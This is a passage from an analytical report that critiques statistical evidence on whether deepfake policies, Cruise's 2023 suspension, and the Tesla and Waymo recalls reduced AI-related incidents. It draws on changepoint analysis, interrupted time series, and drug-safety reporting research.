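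Abraham and colleagues set α to 1.5, although 0.5 fitted the data better. They thought values below 1 left too little variation for the changepoint search. This reason is questionable because it favours a setting that makes breaks easier to find. However, the shift from low to high risk appeared at every α they tried between 0.5 and 2.

The risk signal is the gap between the actual and expected counts:

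*risk signal = log(actual incidents) − log(expected incidents)*

The signal is expressed in standard deviations from its average. It shows how far the count lies above or below a curve that already includes a growing trend. If the harm rate rose exactly along that curve, the signal would stay flat, so it does not show how much harm deepfakes cause, either in total or per unit of exposure.

The formula also works poorly with small counts. Zero has no logarithm, so the formula needs a substitute value for months without incidents, which include most months before March 2022. In those years, a single incident can change the signal a lot.

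### The break in March 2022

To find changepoints, the team used PELT, an algorithm that Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. The version used here divides a series into segments so as to minimize the sum of squared distances between each value and the mean of its segment, plus a fixed penalty for every break. It runs quickly because it discards any date that can no longer be the most recent break in the best solution.

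Treated as a single segment, the series 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 has a mean of 2 and a cost of 6. A break in the middle reduces the cost to zero but adds one penalty, so PELT reports the break only if the penalty is below 6. With no penalty, every change in value would count as a break. The number of breaks therefore depends on the penalty the analyst chooses.

Abraham and colleagues tried 20 penalties, from 0.5 to 10:

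| Penalty | Segments | Start of each new segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | not listed |
| 1.0 to 2.5 | 5 | July 2020, October 2021, January 2023, February 2025 |
| 3.0 to 7.5 | 3 | July 2020, March 2022 |
| 8.0 to 10.0 | 2 | not listed |

They chose the three-segment version because it appeared at half of the penalties, more than any other. But they spaced the penalties evenly, which favours versions that appear at high values. In proportional terms, the three-segment and five-segment versions are equally stable, since each appears across a two-and-a-half-fold range of penalties. The five-segment version has a break in January 2023, when the raw counts began to surge, but none in March 2022.

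The date of the main break also depends on how quickly the weight given to stars decays. With a half-life of 6 or 12 months, the break came in February 2022. With a half-life of 24 months, it came in September 2021, although the main analysis used the same half-life and penalty and found March 2022. Depending on the settings, the break falls anywhere between September 2021 and January 2023.

Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But in their list of tools, they say Roop "triggered the 2023 viral explosion", which fits the January 2023 break much better. Deepfakes have no official record that could settle the date, unlike driverless-car collisions, which California requires companies to report.

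The database has 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before March 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards. The increase is clear, but it is much harder to say how much of it comes from more deepfakes, more harm per deepfake or closer attention from journalists and editors.

### Before and after 22 policies

For each policy, Abraham and colleagues compared the average risk signal in the three months before and the three months after. They also grouped policies into four waves and compared six-month periods. They tested each difference with a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group. With 22 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant even if no policy had any effect, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. These are the policies they reported in detail, followed by the four waves:

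| Policy or wave | Date | Change in risk signal (standard deviations) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake law | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
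| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |
| Wave 1: early laws and platform bans | January 2020 | +1.00 | 0.007 |
| Wave 2: standards and the EU AI Act proposal | January 2022 | +1.12 | 0.007 |
| Wave 3: global governance | October 2023 | +0.26 | 0.377 |
| Wave 4: labelling by platforms | March 2024 | −0.16 | 0.378 |

Abraham and colleagues call these results descriptive, because policies are not introduced at random and other events may have happened in the same months. They still conclude that measures can work if they reach a chokepoint such as a platform, but that laws and declarations cannot reach anonymous users who already have the software.

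That may be true, but the TikTok result is weak evidence for it. Around August 2020 the database recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, or roughly one every three months. If that rate had stayed the same and incidents happened independently, there would still be a 24% chance of at least one incident in the three months before the policy and none in the three months after. That pattern would appear as a sharp drop in the risk signal.

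The p-value of 0.002 makes the result look far more certain than it is. Months without incidents all receive almost the same value, so a group of them has almost no variation, and even an ordinary difference produces a very large t-statistic. Six months of data can prove little, because six values can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if the three lowest values all came after the policy, a two-sided test based on those arrangements could not give a p-value below 0.1.

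Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Three similar months in a row therefore provide less evidence than three independent ones. A standard t-test treats every month as independent, and adjusting for the number of tests does not fix this.

The timing is also a problem, because PELT placed the start of a low-risk period in July 2020, a month before TikTok's policy. Elsewhere in the paper, Abraham and colleagues call this period "COVID-era suppression". The recorded count averaged 0.2 per month before July 2020 and 0.3 afterwards, so it fell only relative to the expected count, which was rising. A rule on one platform also seems unlikely to have had such a large effect on deepfakes everywhere.

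The same test found an almost equally large increase after Facebook launched its Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build better detection software. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the challenge led people to discover more deepfakes. Chance seems a simpler explanation, but if it explains Facebook's increase, there is little reason to rule it out for TikTok's decrease. Editors added the Tiwari videos after the study. These videos fall within the three months after the challenge, and with so few incidents, one such addition could change the result.

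Other platform policies did not have TikTok's apparent success. Facebook's January 2020 ban on deepfakes was part of a wave of policies that coincided with a significant increase in incidents. The labelling rules that YouTube, Meta and TikTok introduced in 2024 coincided with a small decrease that could easily be due to chance.

### What a null result can mean

Most of the later policies had no detectable effect, but some had not yet had a chance to work. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, so the three months after its entry into force ended before any prohibition applied. The list of 22 policies also includes the European Commission's proposal for the Act in April 2021, more than three years before it became law. A test at that point can show whether companies and users reacted to the announcement, but not whether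 the law works.

It is also unclear how long other items would take to have an effect. The Bletchley Declaration was a statement by governments and placed no duties on people who make deepfakes. If it reduced harm, it did so through later laws or company policies, and nobody could have known in advance whether the effect would arrive within three months.

Even a measure that worked immediately could have gone undetected. From January 2023 to January 2025, the database recorded an average of 6.7 deepfake incidents a month, or about 20 every three months. A measure that cut incidents by 30% would lower the next three-month count to about 14. But the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 6 through chance alone, which is as large as the effect. A standard test would therefore detect the effect less than one time in five, and would miss even a 50% reduction more often than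 not. The real odds of detection are lower still because deepfake incidents come in bursts.

These null results are therefore weak evidence about the safety multiplier. A forecaster who had good reason to expect a multiplier of 0.7 before the test should still expect about 0.7 after it.

### The apparent decline in 2025

In the five-segment version, the risk signal drops from +0.69 to +0.05 standard deviations in February 2025, the month the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect. Recorded deepfake incidents almost doubled at the same time, from 6.7 to 13.2 a month. The signal fell only because the expected count grew even faster, so the drop doesn't show that the Act reduced incidents.

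Abraham and colleagues point out that GitHub stars for deepfake tools had increased substantially, and that incidents per unit of tool availability had returned to their early level. They leave open whether the harm rate had really fallen or the exposure measure had just grown faster than incidents. GitHub stars are a poor measure of use, because a programmer can star a tool without making a deepfake and a fraudster can make hundreds with a commercial app that has no stars.

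Their own numbers also contradict the claim that the rate had returned to its early level. Incidents rose from 0.2 a month before July 2020 to 13.2 a month in 2025, a 66-fold increase. The exposure index runs from 10 to 100, so it cannot have risen more than tenfold. Even allowing for rounding, incidents per unit of the index must have been at least five times as high in 2025. The gap between the actual count and the regression curve, not the rate, had returned to its early level. The curve includes a term for time squared, so it can rise very steeply at the end of the series, and incidents can grow fast and still fall below it.

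Missing reports explain part of the gap. The 108 entries in Atherton's November-to-January roundup include nine from February to September 2025 with titles that mention deepfakes. Adding them would raise the total for those eight months by 8%, from about 106 to 115. That increase is too small to close the gap, but the count covers only three months of editing and leaves out AI-generated nude images that the titles do not call deepfakes. The true harm rate may also have fallen, but forecasters would need to know how many deepfakes people made to find out.

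A changepoint near the end of a series always deserves suspicion, because right truncation can create one. Suppose 10 incidents happen every month for a year, but some reports for the last three months are still missing, so the database shows nine months of 10 followed by 8, 5 and 2. The sum of squared errors is about 74 with a single segment and about 8 with a break before the last two months. PELT will therefore report a break at any penalty below 66, although only the completeness of the data has changed.

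Abraham and colleagues argue that their main result is safe from this danger because the four months they had to correct make up less than 10% of the 43-month final segment. That argument does not apply to the apparent decline of 2025, because the same four months are half of its eight-month segment. The signal also kept falling steeply within that segment, as it would if more and more reports were missing.

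For live monitoring, they recommend waiting until a decline has lasted a set number of months before accepting it. This prevents false alarms, but forecasters learn of real improvements later. Forecasters can also repeat the analysis on a later data vintage. As the missing reports come in, a real break should stay in February 2025, while a false one will disappear or move forward with the end of the data.

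### Three forecasts from the same counts

Abraham and colleagues also forecast the number of deepfake incidents over the following 12 months. They fitted three models to the same corrected monthly counts and got three very different answers:

| Model | Incidents per month | 95% interval | Assumption behind the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | Incidents return towards a long-run average |
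| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | Incidents level off near their recent level |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | The recent growth trend continues |

A Gaussian process estimates each month mainly from nearby months. As a forecast extends further beyond the data, the observed months affect it less and it moves closer to an average set in advance. The low figure of 2.6 is therefore partly a result of the method. Abraham and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on Gaussian processes for long-range forecasts.

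ARIMA models how the count changes from one month to the next. The study's version has no lasting growth built in, so its forecast soon flattens out. Prophet fits a trend line that can bend at several dates, then extends the last segment. The study's settings let the line bend fairly easily so that it could follow the rapid growth of late 2023.

Each interval measures the uncertainty within one model, assuming that the model's basic idea is right. The intervals leave out uncertainty about which idea is right, which is why the highest and lowest do not overlap. The average of the three forecasts, 9.3 incidents a month, does not show this disagreement, and it would be correct only if the three models' errors happened to cancel out.

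Late reports also affect these forecasts. The ARIMA forecast levels off at 8.8 incidents a month, although the database already averaged 13.2 a month for February to September 2025. This suggests that the last counts in the series were much lower, even after the correction. If they were low only because reports were missing, the forecast for the following year is too low for the same reason.

Later counts already make the lowest forecast look wrong. TechRound reported that Cybernews had counted 179 deepfake incidents in the database for 2025, or about 15 a month, though Cybernews used its own categories. In Atherton's roundup, six entries dated November 2025 and nine dated December mention deepfakes in their titles. These are minimum figures because they omit later additions and similar incidents with other titles, but they are still well above 2.6. They are not enough to choose between the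 other two forecasts.

None of the three models accounts for a new safety measure, and neither does the hackathon forecast. A forecaster who chose the lower forecast because a new law had passed would be treating a model's built-in return to the average as an estimate of the law's effect.

### Interrupted time series with a comparison

Medical researchers have a better method for judging a policy that everyone receives at once. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call interrupted time series analysis arguably the "next best" approach when a randomised trial is impossible. Instead of comparing two averages, it estimates the trend before the policy and extends it to show what would have happened without the policy. The basic equation is:

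*outcome = b₀ + b₁ × T + b₂ × X + b₃ × (T − T₀) × X*

*T* is time, *T₀* is the date of the policy, and *X* is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The trend before the policy is *b₁*, the immediate jump or drop is *b₂*, and the change in the trend is *b₃*. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected this equation in their own widely used tutorial, which originally had *T* in place of *T − T₀*. In the original version, *b₂* measures the gap between the two trend lines at the start of the series instead of at the date of the policy.

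The tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), uses Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places as its example. The data covered 59 months, with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions for acute heart problems each month. Admissions fell by 11% after the ban, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 14%. Adjusting for seasons and extra variation widened the interval but left a clear effect. The deepfake data for 2020 had less than one incident a month, so no choice of equation could have produced a comparable result.

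Lopez Bernal and colleagues stress that researchers should decide in advance whether to expect an immediate drop, a slower trend or a change after a delay. If they choose after looking at the data, they are more likely to mistake chance for an effect. For the AI Act, this would have meant basing the expected date of change on when particular duties began to apply, rather than on when the Act entered into force.

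A single series still cannot separate the effect of a policy from the effect of anything else that happened at the same time. If editors search for more incidents, as they did when they found the Kosovo ones, the added entries could hide the effect of a law that begins in the same month. A comparison series helps by tracking similar incidents that the policy should not affect but whose counts depend on the same journalists, editors and tools.

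Suppose that one platform introduces a strict deepfake policy and others do not. Over equal periods before and after, recorded incidents on that platform rise from 40 to 60, while those on the other platforms rise from 40 to 120. A simple before-and-after test would call the policy a failure. But incidents elsewhere tripled, so without the policy there would probably have been 120 on the first platform as well:

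*safety multiplier = (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (120 ÷ 40) = 0.5*

Growth in exposure, extra media attention and missing reports cancel out of this calculation if they affect both groups equally. The forecaster can therefore make the comparison before all the reports have arrived. A full analysis would also check that the two groups followed similar trends before the policy.

The factors do not cancel if the policy affects the comparison group. If people who make deepfakes move to other platforms, incidents there will rise and the policy will look more effective than it is. It can also look less effective than it is if the announcement leads journalists to look for deepfakes on the first platform. State laws raise similar problems, because someone in a state with a strict law can still receive deepfakes made elsewhere.

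The method also needs enough incidents. If the incidents in the example are independent, the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 0.29 to 0.86, so the policy very probably helped. With a tenth as many incidents, and counts rising from 4 to 6 and from 4 to 12, the estimate would still be 0.5, but the interval would run from 0.09 to 2.7, meaning the policy might have prevented nine-tenths of the harm or nearly tripled it.

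## Cruise's 2023 suspension in two sets of records

For driverless cars, unlike deepfakes, forecasters can check the news-based AI Incident Database against official collision reports, which companies must file by law in California. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged them about 20 feet. Cruise paused its operations that month and later left the market. Both records cover the months around the suspension. A suspension is an unusually clean test for forecasters because it takes full effect almost at once and its date is known.

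### What California requires

*AVOID* (2023), a paper on a worldwide dataset of autonomous vehicle incidents, explains that companies testing such vehicles in California must notify the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days of any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. They must also report each year how many miles their cars drove autonomously. Abraham and colleagues note that companies that don't comply face penalties. A collision should therefore reach the state's files even if no journalist hears of it, and the mileage provides the measure of exposure that most AI incident data lack.

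Dividing crash counts by miles driven can considerably change how companies compare. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) covers 168 crashes, of which Cruise reported about 96 and its main competitor, Waymo, about 62. But Waymo drove 4.1 million test miles from 2015 to 2019, while Cruise drove 1.4 million. Cruise therefore had 67 crashes per million miles and Waymo had 15, although part of that gap may reflect where each company tested.

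Even in California, the harm rate can't be calculated as soon as collisions are reported, because collision reports are due within ten days but mileage is reported annually. The state's utilities commission publishes driverless mileage every quarter, but companies did not have to tell it about crashes that happened under its pilot permit. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) therefore had to take those crashes from federal data.

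### A rise in one record and a fall in the other

Abraham and colleagues compared the six months before the suspension with the six months after it. In the AI Incident Database, the level of autonomous-vehicle incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations. In the state's reports, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to near zero.

The rise of 0.37 standard deviations amounts to roughly two extra incidents in six months, since one standard deviation in this series is about 0.87 incidents a month. The database records an average of 0.62 autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, or about four in six months, and the difference between two such periods typically varies by almost three through chance alone. The p-value was 0.705 after adjustment for the number of events tested. Chance is enough to explain the rise. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of media coverage,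 which is possible, but further articles about the same crash should add reports to an existing entry instead of creating new incidents.

The fall in the state's reports is much harder to dismiss. The researchers ran PELT, the changepoint algorithm from their deepfake study, on Cruise's collisions alone and found a break within three months of the suspension. The positions they give for the two are identical, which puts both in October 2023.

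Combining the data from all companies makes the suspension harder to date. The combined series has a break in August 2023, which Abraham and colleagues link to the suspension, although the suspension came two months later. August was also the month with the most autonomous miles, 1.05 million, so the break may have more to do with mileage.

The researchers tested 17 events, including Cruise's pause, against the database, and none had a statistically significant effect. They had expected eight of them to reduce incidents, but only three of those preceded a fall. The federal road-safety regulator's first policy on automated vehicles preceded a fall of 1.17 standard deviations, and its second, a year later, preceded a rise of 1.97.

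Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies react so quickly to a crash that the months afterwards reflect both the crash and the response. Uber, for example, suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018. This explanation may be true of Uber, but a series with so few incidents would show a similar mix of rises and falls even if the events had no effect.

### How far the two records agree

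The two records differ well beyond the months around the suspension. Abraham and colleagues compared them from January 2019 to February 2025, which they describe as 85 months, although it is only 74. The database listed between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, which means one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The researchers then shifted the database's series by up to six months in either direction, in case it lagged the other. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199. They call this consistent with media delay, but it was not statistically significant. They had tried 13 shifts, and the highest of 13 correlations between two unrelated series of this length would typically be about 0.18.

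They also sorted every month into one of six phases, ranging from no recorded incidents to a persistently high level, once using the database and once using the state's reports. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches will occur by luck, just as two people guessing at random sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

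A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement is the share of matches expected if each phase appeared as often in each record as it did, but independently of the other record. Here it was 9.7%, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Much of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the state's record had no empty months in this classification, so those 46 months could not match. Of the remaining 39 months, 13 matched. Leaving out the empty months would raise kappa to roughly 0.15, which is still poor.

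The changepoints agreed somewhat better. PELT found five in the state's series and three in the database's, and two of them matched exactly, in February 2021 and November 2024. Chance alone would not usually produce two exact matches, so the database probably contains some information about the timing of changes. But November 2024 falls within the six months whose counts the researchers had adjusted for late reports, and the database has no changepoint near Cruise's suspension.

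The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the database, because the two records count different things. The state counts collisions involving companies testing in California. The database's series includes incidents outside California, incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and a case involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. Even a complete database with this scope would not match the state's reports month by month.

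Abraham and colleagues therefore tried reading the entries instead of counting them. They set aside Tesla and concentrated on California. They identified three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They claim in the abstract of the conference version that expert reading finds boundaries that the statistics miss.

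The researchers already knew the industry's history, so the test was not blind. Their June 2022 date is also six months from the nearest changepoint in the state's data. A better test would give the entries to experts who had not seen the state's reports. Still, anyone who reads that Cruise has stopped driving can lower a forecast of Cruise collisions the same day, without waiting for the count to fall.

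### Why late reports do not explain the gap

The researchers counted incidents by the month in which they happened, so reporting delays can lower the counts only for recent months. Delays therefore cannot explain why the two records disagree across years of older months, for which the late reports have already arrived.

The share of collisions that ever reach the database matters much more than reporting delay. The state's file contained 793 collision reports, while the database contained 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from all locations between July 2014 and February 2025. Even if all 75 were California collisions, fewer than one in ten of the state's collisions would have an entry, and correcting for delay could not recover the rest.

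The delay correction has problems of its own. Abraham and colleagues modelled the delays with a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Its centre, μ, is 2.84 and its spread, σ, is 2.59, with delays measured in days. The median of about 17 days is e to the power of 2.84. The share of reports that arrive within *d* days is:

*share reported = Φ((ln d − 2.84) ÷ 2.59)*

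Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For six months, or about 183 days, the expression in brackets is 0.91 and the share is 82%. The large spread makes the rest arrive very slowly:

| Time since the incident | Share of reports that have arrived |
|---|---|
| 17 days | 50% |
| 1 month | 59% |
| 6 months | 82% |
| 1 year | 88% |
| 3 years | 95% |

The researchers chose a six-month correction window to cover 95% of delays, but their fitted curve implies that 18% of delays are longer than six months. By that curve, a window covering 95% would have to last more than three years. Either the curve overestimates the number of late reports or the window is too short.

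One possible reason for the mismatch is that the method appears to measure a delay for every report, including follow-up articles. The 75 incidents have 565 reports between them. A story about a court case two years after a crash would count as a long delay, even if the crash was in the news from the start. A forecaster who wants to know when incidents become visible should use only the first report of each incident.

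If the curve is right, the six-month cutoff produces a false improvement. The data for a month seven months ago would include only about 83% of its eventual incidents but receive no correction. Compared with a complete month from several years earlier, that month would appear to have a safety multiplier of 0.83 even if nothing had changed. The error matters to a forecaster looking for a modest effect, but it is far too small to explain why the database missed most of the state's collisions.

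### What the suspension says about safety

The drop in Cruise's collisions shows how quickly mandatory reports can reflect a large change. The collisions stopped because the cars stopped driving, so the drop does not show that the cars became safer. With no miles driven, harm per mile cannot be calculated.

A suspension can lower an industry's harm rate without making any car safer. In the 2015–2019 figures, Cruise and Waymo together had about 158 crashes in 5.5 million miles, or 29 per million. If Cruise had not driven its share of those miles, the rate would have fallen by almost half, to Waymo's 15 per million.

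How many crashes a suspension prevents also depends on who takes over the trips. If Waymo had driven Cruise's 1.4 million miles at its own crash rate, there would have been about 21 crashes instead of 96, so the suspension would have prevented about 75. A forecaster should therefore set Cruise's exposure to zero from the date of the suspension, consider whether competitors will expand, and keep the old estimate of Cruise's harm rate in case its cars return unchanged.

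Abraham and colleagues calculated a harm rate for the database's incidents. From December 2020 to November 2024, they counted 39 incidents and 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly over the period while the raw count stayed flat, which they took as a sign that the incidents reflect growing use rather than growing danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the calculation divides incidents from many places by miles driven only in California. If companies expanded outside California, the rate could rise without any change in safety.

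### How many incidents it takes to see a halving

The database contains too few autonomous-vehicle incidents to give forecasters much chance of detecting a change in safety during these years, even with perfect reporting. Suppose a forecaster knows that exactly 20 incidents would be expected without a new measure. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer is 4% if the measure has no effect, and 79% if it halves the expected number to 10. Treating 12 or fewer as evidence of a fall would therefore roughly meet the common standards for a statistical test, which are a false alarm rate below 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

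For a safety multiplier *m*, the number of incidents needed at those standards is approximately:

*expected incidents without the measure = ((1.645 + 0.84 × √m) ÷ (1 − m))²*

The value 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, using a one-sided test that looks only for a fall, and 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With *m* = 0.5, the formula gives 20. Dividing by the number of incidents in a normal month gives the waiting time:

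| Safety multiplier | Expected incidents needed | AI Incident Database (0.62 a month) | Cruise's state reports (7 a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all incidents stop) | 3 | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 0.5 | 20 | 32 months | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 61 | 8 years | 9 months |
| 0.9 | about 600 | 80 years | 7 years |

The first row uses an exact calculation because the formula is less accurate when there are very few incidents. If a measure had halved all autonomous-vehicle incidents from October 2023 on, detecting the change in the database would have required data up to June 2026. Those data would also have to be complete, so the reporting delay would lengthen the wait. Cruise's suspension stopped only one company's incidents, so it was much harder to detect than a halving of all incidents.

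These waiting times are optimistic because they assume that the expected number of incidents is known exactly and that exposure stays constant. Estimating the expected number from an equally long period before the measure would nearly double the number of incidents needed, and the forecaster would have to adjust for any change in exposure. Autonomous-vehicle incidents are fairly independent of one another, with a variance 1.2 times their mean, close to the ratio of 1 that a Poisson model assumes. The extra variance would lengthen the 32 months to about 39. The wait would be longer for incidents that come in bursts, such as deepfakes.

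### When a warning raises the count

The calculation assumes that a constant share of incidents is reported, but a scandal can change that share too. After a widely publicised crash, journalists may write about minor collisions they would once have ignored.

Drug regulators have studied this problem for years. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to analysing side-effect reports, calls it stimulated reporting or notoriety bias, and cautions that media attention and official warnings can cause it. Much of the research uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Reporting System, which relies heavily on voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. Since March 2026, the FDA has presented these data through a new public dashboard, described in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug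 Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026).

One of the largest jumps in reports followed the FDA's June 2011 warning that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer. Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting*, found 63 reports of bladder cancer linked to the drug in the two years before the warning and 1,351 in the year after it. The quarterly rate rose roughly 43-fold, and bladder cancer went from 9% of the reports about the drug to 80%.

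More than 10,000 people later sued over bladder cancer, and a $2.4 billion settlement followed in 2015. Moore and colleagues think that lawyers' advertisements for clients probably encouraged people to report, although only two of the reports after the warning carried a litigation code. They also note that so many credible claims may mean the harm really was widespread. The reports alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

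The pioglitazone warning was not typical of the 16 that Moore and colleagues examined. Reporting of the side effect rose clearly after four warnings, rose slightly after three, and showed no statistically significant change after seven. The researchers could not assess the other two. Earlier studies that found stimulated reporting had usually looked at one drug or a small group of drugs. Researchers tend to choose such cases because something notable happened, so these cases are a poor guide to what usually follows a warning.

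Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, found even less of an effect. They looked at FDA alerts for 100 drugs and, where the data allowed, compared each alert with a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters earlier. In the short term, reports rose by at least half after 7 of 43 real alerts and after 7 of 43 sham ones. Over the following year, reports of the side effects named in the alerts fell by a median of 5% after real alerts and rose by a median of 59% after sham ones.

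That last result probably reflects the choice of sham dates more than the alerts themselves. The four quarters after a sham alert are the four just before the real one, when a growing number of reports may have prompted the FDA to act. A sham alert therefore often precedes a rise, which makes the real alert look harmless by comparison. Four of the five researchers also worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analyses these reports and had an interest in their reliability.

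Regulators sometimes try to increase reporting. The European Union, for example, puts a black triangle in the product information of medicines under additional monitoring to encourage people to report side effects. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) studied 11 substances in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, adjusting for how many people were taking them. Reports did not jump immediately for any of the substances, but then rose gradually for two and fell gradually for three.

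One of the two, denosumab, allowed a natural comparison because it is sold as two products and only one had the triangle. Reports for the product with the triangle rose by 13% a month, while reports for the other stayed flat. Segec and colleagues caution that packages already in circulation kept their old leaflets, so a year may have been too short to see the full effect.

Television can work much faster. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020), the national monitoring centre received about 6 reports of side effects per month before any media coverage, about 26 per month around the time of three newspaper stories, and 79 per month while a series of television reports was running. Reports of suicidal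 thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 per month.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms, or blame a medicine for symptoms they already had, because they expect side effects. If so, the coverage changed some patients' health as well as their willingness to report. Passengers' expectations don't affect how often a driverless car crashes, so for these cars the main concern is how coverage affects reporting.

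The New Zealand reports returned to their earlier level within months of the broadcasts. If the health authorities had introduced a safety measure in January 2019, after the coverage had ended, a before-and-after comparison would have shown a fall of about 90%, even if the measure had no effect. Safety measures for AI systems often follow a scandal, so the months just before them are a poor baseline. A forecaster should use a longer period that ends before the scandal, or rely on records such as California's, where the duty to report does not depend on publicity.

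Discounting every rise in reports after a warning would be equally wrong. Half of the 14 warnings that Moore and colleagues could assess had no clear effect on reporting, and where reports do increase, harm or use may have increased too. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists*, for example, shows a jump in hair-loss reports for the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide around the time of an FDA warning in 2023. Many more people had also begun taking the drugs, so without a count of users nobody can say how much of the jump came from the warning.

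## Crash and violation reports after Tesla's and Waymo's software fixes

After a recall, a regulator has to judge the fix before cars have driven far with it and while reports are still coming in. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, calls this check a recall query. It opened one on Tesla in April 2024 and one on Waymo in November 2026, because both companies' cars were still having the kinds of incident that had prompted the recalls. NHTSA had a small number of crashes by which to judge Tesla's fix, but it could judge Waymo's by traffic violations, which are far more frequent than crashes and so reveal a failed fix sooner.

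### Twenty crashes after Tesla's recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay attentive. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Its software update enlarged the warnings, monitored drivers more strictly and suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated inattention. On 25 April 2024, 19 weeks after the recall, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query into whether the update worked. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the original investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

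NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. Six involved a loss of control on slippery roads, and five happened after the driver accidentally overrode the automatic steering.

These crashes prove that the update did not prevent every crash, but not that it failed. To judge that, NHTSA needed to know how many crashes to expect if the update had no effect:

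*expected crashes = miles driven on Autopilot with the update × crashes per mile before the update*

The 20 crashes suggest a safety multiplier of 0.5 if 40 would have been expected without the fix, and no effect if 20 would have been. Tesla had updated 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 90%, by the end of March 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That count is only a first step towards estimating the expected crashes, because an updated car adds nothing to them if its owner never turns Autopilot on.

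NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage since the recall in three groups: Autopilot on with the update, Autopilot on without it, and Autopilot off. It also asked for monthly mileage back to January 2021. The longer history matters because the 19 weeks covered most of a winter, when roads are slippery, so comparing them with a full-year average could make the update look worse than it was.

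Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and crashes in high-speed turn lanes, so a drop in those crashes would not necessarily be due to the recall. NHTSA asked Tesla how many crashes it had expected each update to prevent and how many each had prevented.

The agency also had evidence that did not depend on crash counts. Its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. One of the new features, a simpler way to activate Autopilot, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off even while driving.

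Those findings are leading indicators that give a forecaster reason to expect a smaller effect than the recall's description suggests. But they cover only parts of the update, so a forecaster cannot use them to derive a multiplier for all crashes.

The inquiry still appears to be open, with no published finding on whether the update worked. Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars by the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many crashes the update prevented.

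### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. NHTSA began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025, after media reports that one of its robotaxis had driven around a stopped school bus. In the document opening the inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week.

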